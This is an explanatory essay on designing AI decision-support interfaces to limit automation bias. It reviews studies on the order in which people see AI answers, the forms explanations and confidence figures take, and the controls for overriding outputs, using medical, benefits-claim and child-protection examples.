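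Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI second, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 90, which appears to be the median). The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about −2 to 8 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 per cent better than those who saw it second (p = 0.026).

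The AI's second opinion may have been less independent than intended. The researchers told the system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but gave it both together. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48 per cent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. When the person answers first, the AI can therefore anchor on their answer instead of the other way round. The software should finish and store its analysis before it receives the person's answer, because an instruction to ignore the answer may not work.

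*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two orders with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who judged photographs of skin conditions. Order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, whose correct answers all came from cases where the AI was right. Among the public, their share was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when people saw the AI first, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who also read an explanation from a language model.

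This is weaker evidence for a person-first design than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call it clear. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, stresses that even physicians became more deferential, but the measure of deference partly reflects how hard the cases were. Each participant saw only two or three wrong outputs, and anyone who got all those cases wrong could count as deferential, whether or not the AI had influenced them. Without help, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. A physician with that accuracy would get both of two cases wrong about 78 per cent of the time, even without looking at the AI.

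People usually recommend person-first designs for situations where a machine starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation directly. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 heart recordings, watched them as moving graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last ten, the graph also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

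Half the participants saw the AI's answer before the recording, and half classified the recording themselves first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the machine-first group was right 65 per cent of the time and the person-first group 52 per cent. Only two answers were possible, so the person-first group ended up agreeing with the AI in nearly half the cases. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate over the trial, so some of them changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

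This result is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but individual scores varied widely, and their spread implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the difference in the last block. The result still counts against relying on a first answer as a safeguard, because it shows no sign of the expected benefit.

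Only 12.5 per cent of participants, three in each group, mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5 per cent reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

### What could explain the different results

Much of the difference may come from the quality of the AI. In the experiments with meals and X-rays, cognitive forcing or having people answer first made them follow the machine less, whether it was right or wrong. The break-even rule for overrides therefore also applies to the order of steps. If having people answer first raises their accuracy by *G* when the machine is wrong and lowers it by *L* when the machine is right, it improves overall accuracy only when the machine's accuracy, *p*, is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

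Across all three forms of forcing, *G* was 19 points for the meals and *L* was about 5, so forcing would help if the AI were right less than about 79 per cent of the time. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time, which is close to break-even, so the overall scores hardly differed. For the X-ray findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most, answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. This puts break-even at 67 per cent, and the AI was far more accurate. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the results of Everett and colleagues, whose doctors had a strong AI and did at least as well when they saw its answer first.

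The same reasoning predicts that answering first should have helped when the heart-sound AI failed, and it did not. The stated accuracy may explain why. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 per cent of recordings correctly by herself, and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. With two possible answers, and with *q* as her accuracy, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

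| Machine's accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as stated) | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

A doctor who believes the machine's stated accuracy should accept its answer whenever they disagree. Once its accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, she should usually keep her own answer. Recording her answer first makes the disagreement plain, but it doesn't show which row of the table applies.

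The middle column could show her that the machine is getting worse, because disagreements would become more frequent. But a doctor may read a run of disagreements as a sign that she is getting worse herself. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants in the person-first group became less confident in their first answers over the trial, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that doctors questioned their own judgement before they questioned a system with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer, so it disagreed most often with the doctors who interpreted the recordings most accurately.

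Whether seeing the AI's answer first does harm may also depend on the task. An AI that lists five possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of one she had not considered, and she can check it against the patient's notes. This may be why seeing the AI's list first did not hurt Everett's doctors. The heart-sound AI could only answer "normal" or "abnormal". Participants who disagreed could replay the recording but had little other evidence, and nearly half of all participants had no professional experience.

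If these explanations are right, a person-first design should show more than the machine's verdict at the second step, such as how often the person and the machine have disagreed recently and how often they normally do. If they usually disagree on two cases in ten and have just disagreed on eight, someone should check the machine. One person's last ten cases will not reveal a smaller decline, since a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent would add only about two disagreements. The office can detect it much sooner by pooling the records of all its staff. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

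### What answering first costs and what it may preserve

Doctors in Everett's trial took an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds (p = 0.016), which would add up to 46 minutes over a day of 30 cases. In the X-ray study, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's output afterwards and may have saved time by ignoring it.

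But answering first may help people keep their skills, because they still make the judgement themselves. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and none of these experiments was designed to show whether skills fade over months or years.

An office can save most of this time by asking for a first answer in only some cases, chosen at random. If it asks in one case in five, the 46 minutes fall to about nine. Staff still practise on whole cases, and the office gets a regular record of how accurate they are without the machine and how often they disagree with it. The field for the first answer should start blank. In the X-ray study, every finding started at "no" with a likelihood of 0 per cent, and about three-quarters of the likelihoods stayed at zero. Most findings were absent, but nobody can tell from the records which zeros were judgements and which were defaults that the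 radiologist never touched.

A caseworker who has just taken a call about a child has already thought about whether to investigate, so she can record her view with little extra effort before she opens the score. What she heard on the call also gives her a reason to keep her view if the score contradicts it. When a doctor is using a highly accurate AI to help think of every possible diagnosis, it may be better to show the AI's list early, provided the patient's notes stay open beside it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a possible compromise in which the doctor gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but it would let the AI add possibilities without giving a verdict that the doctor could simply adopt.

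## Choose the form of the output, its explanation and its stated confidence

After an office decides when an officer sees the software's output, it has to choose what the output contains. The cleaner's claim can illustrate the options. The software wrongly recommends refusing it because two paydays doubled her total for May.

| Form of the output | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Refuse: income over limit" |
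| Probability | "Chance that income is over the limit: 94%" |
| Ranked list | "Possible reasons for the higher income: 1. pay rise, 2. extra hours, 3. two paydays in one month" |
| Evidence for and against | "For a pay rise: the May total is double April's. Against: both payments were £900, 28 days apart" |
| Question | "Which weeks did each payment cover?" |
| Verdict with counter-evidence | "Refuse: income over limit. But both payments were £900, 28 days apart" |

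The verdict is the quickest to read and the easiest to adopt without thinking. The probability looks more informative, but it is based on the same monthly total. The ranked list contains the right explanation, but an officer who trusts the ranking may stop at the first entry. The officer draws his own conclusion from the evidence for and against, but the software can supply that evidence only if it has the pay dates. The question is useful even if the software has only monthly totals, because the software can detect that an income has doubled without a record of the cause. The officer then finds the answer in the payslips or asks the cleaner.

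Changing the form of a language model's output may also change its answer. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) draws on 113 papers to identify 17 roles that people give language models in decision-making, and compares roles on real diagnostic cases. The choice of role could alter both the model's output and the decision. An office that switches from verdicts to lists of evidence should therefore measure the model's accuracy again.

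### Support without a recommendation

In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. In 2023, computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that designers drop the recommendation. In his "evaluative AI", the person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the software supplies evidence for and against each.

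In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested a design of this kind on 290 people in the UK. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, a task made harder by deliberately misleading words. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4. One of these saw it alone, one saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and the uncertainty but saw no recommendation. The researchers chose the AI's outputs so that 70 per cent were right.

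The groups differed in how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present, as measured by the criterion *c*. They did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (*d′*). People without AI were very cautious, with a *c* of about 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. An explanation without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

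A shift like this can change who suffers from errors even if the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a caseworker with a *d′* of 1 handles 1,000 reports, of which 270 need an investigation. The table shows the results under the criterion of the group without AI and under that of the group with explained recommendations.

| *c* | Necessary investigations opened | Needless investigations opened | Correct decisions |
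|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 69 of 270 | 35 of 730 | 76% |
| 0.82 | 101 of 270 | 68 of 730 | 76% |

A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and favour designs that leave people's own threshold where it was. In the example, the lower threshold finds 32 more children who need help but leads to 33 more needless investigations, and many offices would accept that. The recommendations also moved participants closer to a neutral criterion of zero, because those without AI were so reluctant to say yes. A stronger objection is that the screen moved the threshold without anyone deciding that it should. An office can address this by measuring *c* for each design and choosing the value it wants.

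The case for removing the recommendation is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The drops of 0.09 and 0.19 each have a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between the two designs could easily be due to chance. The contrast with explained recommendations is much clearer. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The first group's sensitivity improved the most between the practice round and the test, which may mean they were learning more, but 20 puzzles are too few to show whether this would continue.

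Benk and Miller report that "experts", who in this study were members of the public good at word puzzles, were just as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The result is a reason to test experienced caseworkers too, but it can't show how they would behave.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Other designers keep the recommendation and add something that challenges it. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two examples. *Reflection machines*, which Haselager and colleagues developed for medicine, put questions to the user, such as why the system might have made this recommendation, what else could explain the findings and what the system may have overlooked. *Defeaters*, which Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025, are signals that a particular output may be wrong.

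An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data or the processing behind an output, such as a note that the cleaner's May total may cover more than one pay period. A *rebutting* defeater supports a different conclusion, such as a note that her average income is £975 a month, which is under the limit. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias. In their medical example, a system diagnoses condition A from a scan and then displays the laboratory values that fit condition B better.

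One objection is that people may defer to the challenger just as they deferred to the original output. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine mostly asks questions, which are neither true nor false and so give people less to adopt. This is only partly convincing, because questions can steer people too. An officer who reads "Could she have undeclared income?" will probably look at the cleaner's file with more suspicion.

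Jovchevski and colleagues accept that staff may come to treat the questions as a formality and that too many defeaters may overload them. When to warn therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a warning on only the refusals with a double payday would be justified 77 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a warning on every refusal, which officers would soon stop reading.

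The case for both tools rests on argument and examples. An office that wants to use them can test them by planting errors in the outputs. Unless some of these errors trigger no warning, the office won't find out whether officers have started to take the lack of a warning as a sign that the output is right.

### Chat or a fixed display

Language models have made it practical to ask for information in a conversation. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts and tables. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers three manufacturing problems, each requiring them to combine more information than the last.

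| Problem | Accuracy score with chat | Accuracy score with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 93% | 86% |
| Intermediate | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Only the difference on the simplest problem was statistically significant. Chat users also found the work less demanding, though this advantage shrank by more than half from the simplest problem to the hardest. On the hardest problem, chat still made the work feel easier but did not make people more accurate. Everyone solved the problems in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the pattern.

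The cleaner's claim suggests why a conversation may help less as a case becomes more complicated. An officer who types "What was her income in May?" gets the reply "£1,800", which is correct but misleading. He will learn about the two paydays only if he thinks to ask. On a display that lists her payments by date, he can notice them even if he doesn't think to look for them. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with such a display, so that people can ask questions while the underlying data stay in view. Chat users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on the information alone, so they may have sensed this need themselves.

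### Who the advice seems to come from

People can respond differently to the same advice depending on whether they think a person or a machine produced it. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 84 students rated identical reasoning as more objective and rational when they believed it came from an expert system.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether attributing a mistake to AI or to a colleague affects how well professionals correct it. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and said the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half the teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved 2, so the 5 was too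 generous. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended an average of 1.4 points away from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI ended 1.6 points away. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Goulas and colleagues describe this as a 22 per cent increase, although the unadjusted difference is closer to 14 per cent.

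When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, but in an analysis of both scenarios together, the label mattered more for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that a strict AI is competent. This explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, and they gave these ratings only after marking the work.

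The label's effect is small compared with the error that remains. Even when the mark came from a colleague and they had the checklist, teachers on average left nearly half of the three-point mistake in place. Anyone who reviews another person's marks may have the same difficulty, so an office can't solve the problem by presenting the machine's marks as a colleague's. The label doesn't always matter, either. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Howard and colleagues in which people matching photographs of faces trusted advice from an AI more than advice from other people, but the source had no effect on their performance.

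If the interface hides the source, the officer may also think a colleague recommended the refusal and assume that somebody has read the payslips. A good label therefore describes how the output was produced and checked, for example "Calculated from monthly totals. Nobody has checked the pay dates." The teachers' results also suggest that a benefits office should test separately how well staff catch wrong refusals and wrong approvals, since they may be better at catching one than the other.

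### Why explanations often raise agreement

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people reject a machine's mistakes and accept its good answers, by letting them judge each answer by the reason given for it. An officer who reads only "Refuse" cannot see what went wrong if the answer is wrong. If he reads "Refuse, because income rose from £900 to £1,800 in one month", he may wonder why it doubled and look at the payslips.

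Early experiments seemed to support this, because people often made better decisions with explanations. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the AI in many of these studies was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

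Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by choosing tasks, such as reading comprehension, on which people and the AI were about equally good. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and were no improvement over the answers alone, even when humans had written the explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar result among 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

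An explanation may make people more likely to agree with an algorithm by making the algorithm look competent. It also usually gives reasons for only one answer, and someone who has just read three reasons to refuse a claim may find it harder to think of reasons to grant it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate such influences. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had manipulated to make recognisable mistakes. Half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate.

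Participants who saw explanations found the system somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent switched to its answer more often, and the association was about equally strong for right and wrong answers (a coefficient of 0.17 for both). For wrong answers, the researchers split this association into three parts. Perceived transparency itself was associated with fewer switches (−0.26). But people who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with more switches (contributing +0.21 and +0.22).

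The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have described it more favourably because of that. The figures also describe differences in how transparent people found the system. Explanations changed this impression only modestly, so adding one would have a much smaller effect than the figures suggest. With these reservations, the study fits the older results. Feeling that they understand a system seems to make people find its advice more persuasive in general, without helping them much to tell good advice from bad.

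### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the machine's answer or accept it, and these options differ in the effort they take and the benefits they bring. An explanation gives people a reason to check the answer if it makes checking much easier, but accepting the answer stays as attractive as before if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task.

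Suppose one output in ten is wrong, a check would reveal 80 per cent of the errors, and the officer would spend 20 minutes to avoid an error. Checking an output is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 20, or 1.6 minutes, to him. He will make a check that takes 30 seconds and skip one that takes five minutes. Even if he valued avoiding an error at an hour, he would still skip the five-minute check, because it would be worth only 4.8 minutes to him. The cleaner, who may lose her home, would value the check much more, but she doesn't decide how the officer spends his time. People may behave roughly as if they did this calculation, though they don't do it consciously.

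Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without them. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to use reduced it more. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. People attached a higher monetary value to explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes.

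A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone who traces a proposed route can see whether it hits a wall. Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps people outperform the machine only if it lets them verify the answer, and that few real tasks allow this. In the used-car task, a participant could learn that low mileage had raised the AI's estimate, but she still needed to know about car prices to judge whether the car was worth more than $15,000.

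Together, the two arguments imply that a check is useful only if it can settle something and someone has time to do it. A designer can therefore ask which part of an output an explanation would allow someone to verify. The cleaner's refusal follows from a rule and a few facts, so displaying her pay dates and the averaging rule can show that it is wrong. A child-protection score is a prediction, and a list of the factors behind it can't show whether the child will come to harm. But the list can help a caseworker find faulty inputs. If it includes "two earlier referrals", she can check whether those referrals concern this child.

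### Fluent text and citations

Language models can explain any answer, even a wrong one, in confident, well-organised prose. If an officer asks a model to justify refusing the cleaner's claim and then to justify granting it, both letters may read equally well, so he can learn little from the quality of the writing about which decision is right. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

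Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. As in the older experiments, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

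The result for sources fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, since following a link is quicker than searching from scratch. But the protection depends on people opening the link. Ding and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. A citation that nobody opens can therefore increase trust without providing any evidence.

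A designer can make citations much faster to check by showing the cited passage beside each statement instead of only linking to the document. Suppose a model summarises a child's file and cites 12 documents. If the caseworker needs two minutes to open each one and find the relevant passage, checking them all takes 24 minutes, and she will probably check one or none. If the exact passage appears beside each statement and comparing the two takes ten seconds, checking all 12 takes two minutes. Ordinary software can first confirm that each quoted passage occurs in the document, which removes invented quotations before she sees them.

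She then has to judge whether the passage supports the statement. "The mother did not attend" may be an accurate quotation from a letter about an appointment that the clinic had cancelled. Checking the citations also won't reveal a worrying letter that the summary left out, so the summary needs to list the documents it doesn't cite.

### What a confidence figure means

Many systems attach a percentage to their output, and people can easily misread it. If a child-protection model gives a 12 per cent chance that a child will be removed from home, that figure is the child's risk of removal. It doesn't mean that the model has a 12 per cent chance of being right, or that the child has an 88 per cent chance of being safe. A confidence figure should give the chance that the output is correct. A screen that shows either number needs to label it as risk or confidence.

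Confidence figures are *calibrated* if they match how often the machine is right. About 80 per cent of the outputs with a stated confidence of 80 per cent should be correct. The table describes a calibrated system that assesses 1,000 benefits claims and is right on 900. The last column is based on three assumptions: each claim has two possible answers, the officer alone would decide 80 per cent of claims correctly in every group, and his errors are unrelated to the machine's.

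| Stated confidence | Claims | Machine right | Chance that the machine is right when the officer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 588 | 92% |
| 84% | 300 | 252 | 57% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 27% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 900 | 69% |

An officer who knows only the machine's average accuracy of 90 per cent should accept its answer whenever it differs from his own, because the machine is right in 69 per cent of those cases. He will then get 900 claims right, the same as the machine alone. With the separate confidence figures, he can keep his own answer on the 100 claims in the third row and get 80 of them right instead of 60, for a total of 920. This gain depends on his using information that the machine doesn't. If he also finds those claims hard and gets only 60 of the 100 right, the confidence figures bring no improvement.

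To be useful, confidence figures need to separate the easy claims from the hard ones as well as be calibrated. If the same system stated a confidence of 90 per cent for every claim, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but the officer could not tell which claims to doubt.

Even an accurate confidence figure describes a group of claims, and the officer may know that the claim in front of him belongs to an unusual part of that group. The machine makes 12 errors among the 600 claims it marks as 98 per cent certain. Suppose 20 of these claims come from people who are paid every four weeks, and ten of the 12 errors are among them. The machine is then right on only half of those 20 claims, and on 578 of the other 580. An officer who notices that the cleaner is paid every four weeks should treat the "98 per cent" on her refusal as about 50 per cent.

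Confidence figures can still help an office decide where to look first. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), an AI marked papers used in olympiad selection, and its confidence ratings were a useful guide to which answers examiners should review. However, some of its high-confidence marks differed from the official ones, so the researchers advise examiners to check every mark before accepting it as final. No second set of examiners marked the same papers, so some of these differences may be errors by the human examiners.

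### What displays of uncertainty have achieved

Kokje and colleagues tested whether telling people an AI's overall accuracy changes how they use it. In their first experiment, 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They judged one set of pairs without AI and three sets with it. The researchers described the AI's accuracy as 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown, but the same AI produced all the outputs and was right about 93 per cent of the time.

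Performance did not differ significantly between the three stated accuracies. People seemed to follow the AI a little less when they thought it was 70 per cent accurate, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 14 pairs had wrong outputs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on errors. An average accuracy does not show people which outputs are wrong, so at most it can make them more or less willing to follow all of them. In the heart-sound study described earlier, a reported accuracy of 96 per cent may have made doctors less likely to notice that the system was failing.

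In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, information about the individual case made people more certain without helping them catch the AI's errors. They gave 75 people the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" on pairs of faces, and for half the pairs they added a percentage for how similar the faces were. The similarity score raised performance by 1.13 per cent overall, and the gain came from pairs on which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though not significantly so. People were also more likely to call their answer definite when they saw the score.

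A likely reason is that people can mistake a similarity score for a confidence score. The AI classed two faces as a match if their similarity was at least 60 per cent, so 62 per cent was a marginal match and 25 per cent was a clear mismatch. Someone who doesn't know the threshold could easily read 62 per cent as fairly strong support for a match and 25 per cent as an uncertain result. Designers should convert such scores into the share of similar cases that the system gets right, or at least mark the threshold on the scale.

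Real confidence figures have done somewhat better. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability in each case, but did not improve their decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks, since otherwise they can recognise a doubtful output but have nothing better to replace it with. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model opened its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though they still followed some of its mistakes. Such phrases can help only if the model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Designers have to test this, because a model can produce hesitant language as easily as confident language.

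A system's stated doubt is more useful if it directs people to evidence. An officer who reads "Confidence: 60%" knows to be careful but not what to do. The interface could instead show "Of 100 similar claims, about 40 were decided wrongly. Her income doubled in one month, so check the dates on her payslips." This gives him a frequency he can understand, a reason for the doubt and a quick way to settle it. If he has no way to find evidence that would settle it, the office may do better to send the claim to someone who can phone the claimant.

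The office should check the stated figures against its own closed cases before it displays them, and repeat the check when the software or the claimants change. Checking high confidence levels takes many cases. If the software was right on 98 of 100 claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 93 to 99 per cent. With only 100 such claims, the office can't tell whether the software makes one error in a hundred or seven, so it should show a rounded figure or a range instead of "98%".

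## Design the controls for accepting, changing and refusing

An officer who has noticed the two paydays in the cleaner's file still has to stop the refusal. If confirming it takes one click and granting the claim requires filling in a form, agreeing with the system is easier, whatever the file contains. In the annotation experiment with 2,784 people, requiring a little extra effort to make a correction led participants to correct fewer wrong suggestions.

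### Counting the seconds

A designer can measure this pull by listing what each choice requires. Suppose one screen opens with "Refuse" already selected and another opens with nothing selected. The times below are invented, but a designer could get real ones by timing a few officers.

| Choice | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First screen, confirm the refusal | Click "Confirm" | 2 |
| First screen, grant the claim | Click "Change outcome", select "Grant", find a reason in a list of 30, write an explanation, click "Submit" | 117 |
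| Second screen, refuse or grant | Select the outcome, select the document that settled it, click "Submit" | 12 |

An officer who handles 60 claims a day and overrides six spends 13.5 minutes on the first screen's controls and 12 minutes on the second's. If he overrides none, he spends two minutes on the first screen's controls and still spends 12 on the second's. He can therefore save 11.5 minutes a day on the first screen by never overriding.

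The form also changes how sure he has to be before he overrides. Let *q* be the chance, as he sees it, that the output is wrong, *v* the time he would spend to avoid one error, and *t* the extra time that an override takes. Overriding a wrong output avoids an error and overriding a right one creates an error, so an override is worth his trouble only if (2*q* − 1)*v* is greater than *t*, which means:

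*q* > 1/2 + *t*/(2*v*)

Here *t* is 115 seconds. An officer who would spend 20 minutes to avoid an error overrides once he is 55 per cent sure that the output is wrong. The threshold rises to 69 per cent for an officer who would spend five minutes, and to 98 per cent for one who would spend two minutes.

Some offices might want this effect. Many of the bail judges and hiring managers described earlier overrode good recommendations on weak grounds, and a form might have put them off. But a form is a crude filter, because it mostly stops the officers who care least about errors, however good their grounds are. (Penalties for overriding, which a later section covers, have a similar effect.)

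To even out the first screen, the designer can remove the pre-selected answer, offer "Grant" and "Refuse" buttons of the same size, and require a short reason of the same length for either choice. Managers who want longer explanations can request them for a random sample of all decisions. If a decision's consequences call for extra work, that work should depend on the outcome for the claimant. For example, an officer who refuses a claim might have to write the sentence that the cleaner will read in her letter, whether or not the software recommended refusal.

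Explanations for overrides can reveal faults in the software, so offices have good reason to collect them. But an office that asks for explanations only for overrides has no record of why officers agree with the software. Officers can give a reason in a few seconds by selecting the document that settled the claim, and the office can compare their answer with its log of which documents they opened.

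The number of alternatives on the screen may matter too. Medical Economics (2025) and RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* describe a trial by Gemma Altinger, a behavioural economist at the University of Sydney. Physicians decided whether to keep the current plan for a patient due for a hip-surgery referral and for another taking opioids for back pain. Some saw one suitable alternative and others saw two, three or four. Those who saw several left the current plan more often than those who saw one, and were nearly twice as likely to do so in the opioid case. A well-known 1995 study had suggested instead that extra options make physicians more likely to stay with the default.

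The trial suggests that an officer who sees "Refuse" beside "Grant on average income" and "Ask for pay dates" is more likely to consider those two options than one who sees only "Refuse" and "Other". It doesn't show whether longer lists help people tell a good default from a bad one, because the researchers chose only reasonable alternatives.

### The controls a decision-maker needs

Two buttons are too few for most work. The table lists seven controls, using the cleaner's claim as the example.

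| Control | How the officer uses it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replaces £1,800 with her average of £975 and has the software recalculate | He must accept or reject the whole output, and the wrong figure stays in her record |
| Refuse the output | Grants the claim | He signs a decision that he believes is wrong |
| Defer | Leaves the claim open until her payslips arrive | He guesses, and the machine's answer is the easiest guess |
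| Ask for more information | Sends her a question about the pay dates | He has only the data that misled the software |
| Escalate | Passes the claim to a colleague who knows the rules on uneven pay | He decides a question beyond his knowledge or authority |
| Undo | Withdraws a refusal that he confirmed by mistake | A slip of the mouse becomes a decision that she has to appeal against |
| Stop the system | Halts all automatic refusals after finding the same fault in several claims | He corrects one claim at a time while the software refuses others |

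A control can appear on the screen and still be useless. If a deferred claim is automatically refused after seven days, an officer who defers a recommended refusal has only delayed it. If he can escalate a claim only to a manager who has no time to read it, the manager will just pass on the machine's answer. Deferring and escalating can also become ways to avoid deciding, so somebody has to track how long these claims wait and who finally settles them.

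Undoing a decision must also reverse whatever followed from it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that computers had misread. In a quarter of cases, clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs. Correcting the diagnosis later would be little help to a patient whose prescription was not cancelled. In the benefits case, another department may have stopped the cleaner's council tax discount because of the refusal.

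Stopping the system requires a plan for the work the software was doing. An officer who knows that stopping it will leave 800 families without payments will hesitate even when he is sure it is faulty. The office could let any officer pause one kind of output, such as refusals based on monthly income, while approvals continue and a small team checks the paused claims by hand.

### When people are free to refuse and don't

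Good controls let people disagree with an algorithm's output, but people may still not do so. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who were almost completely free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. All the physicians in the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources, or both.

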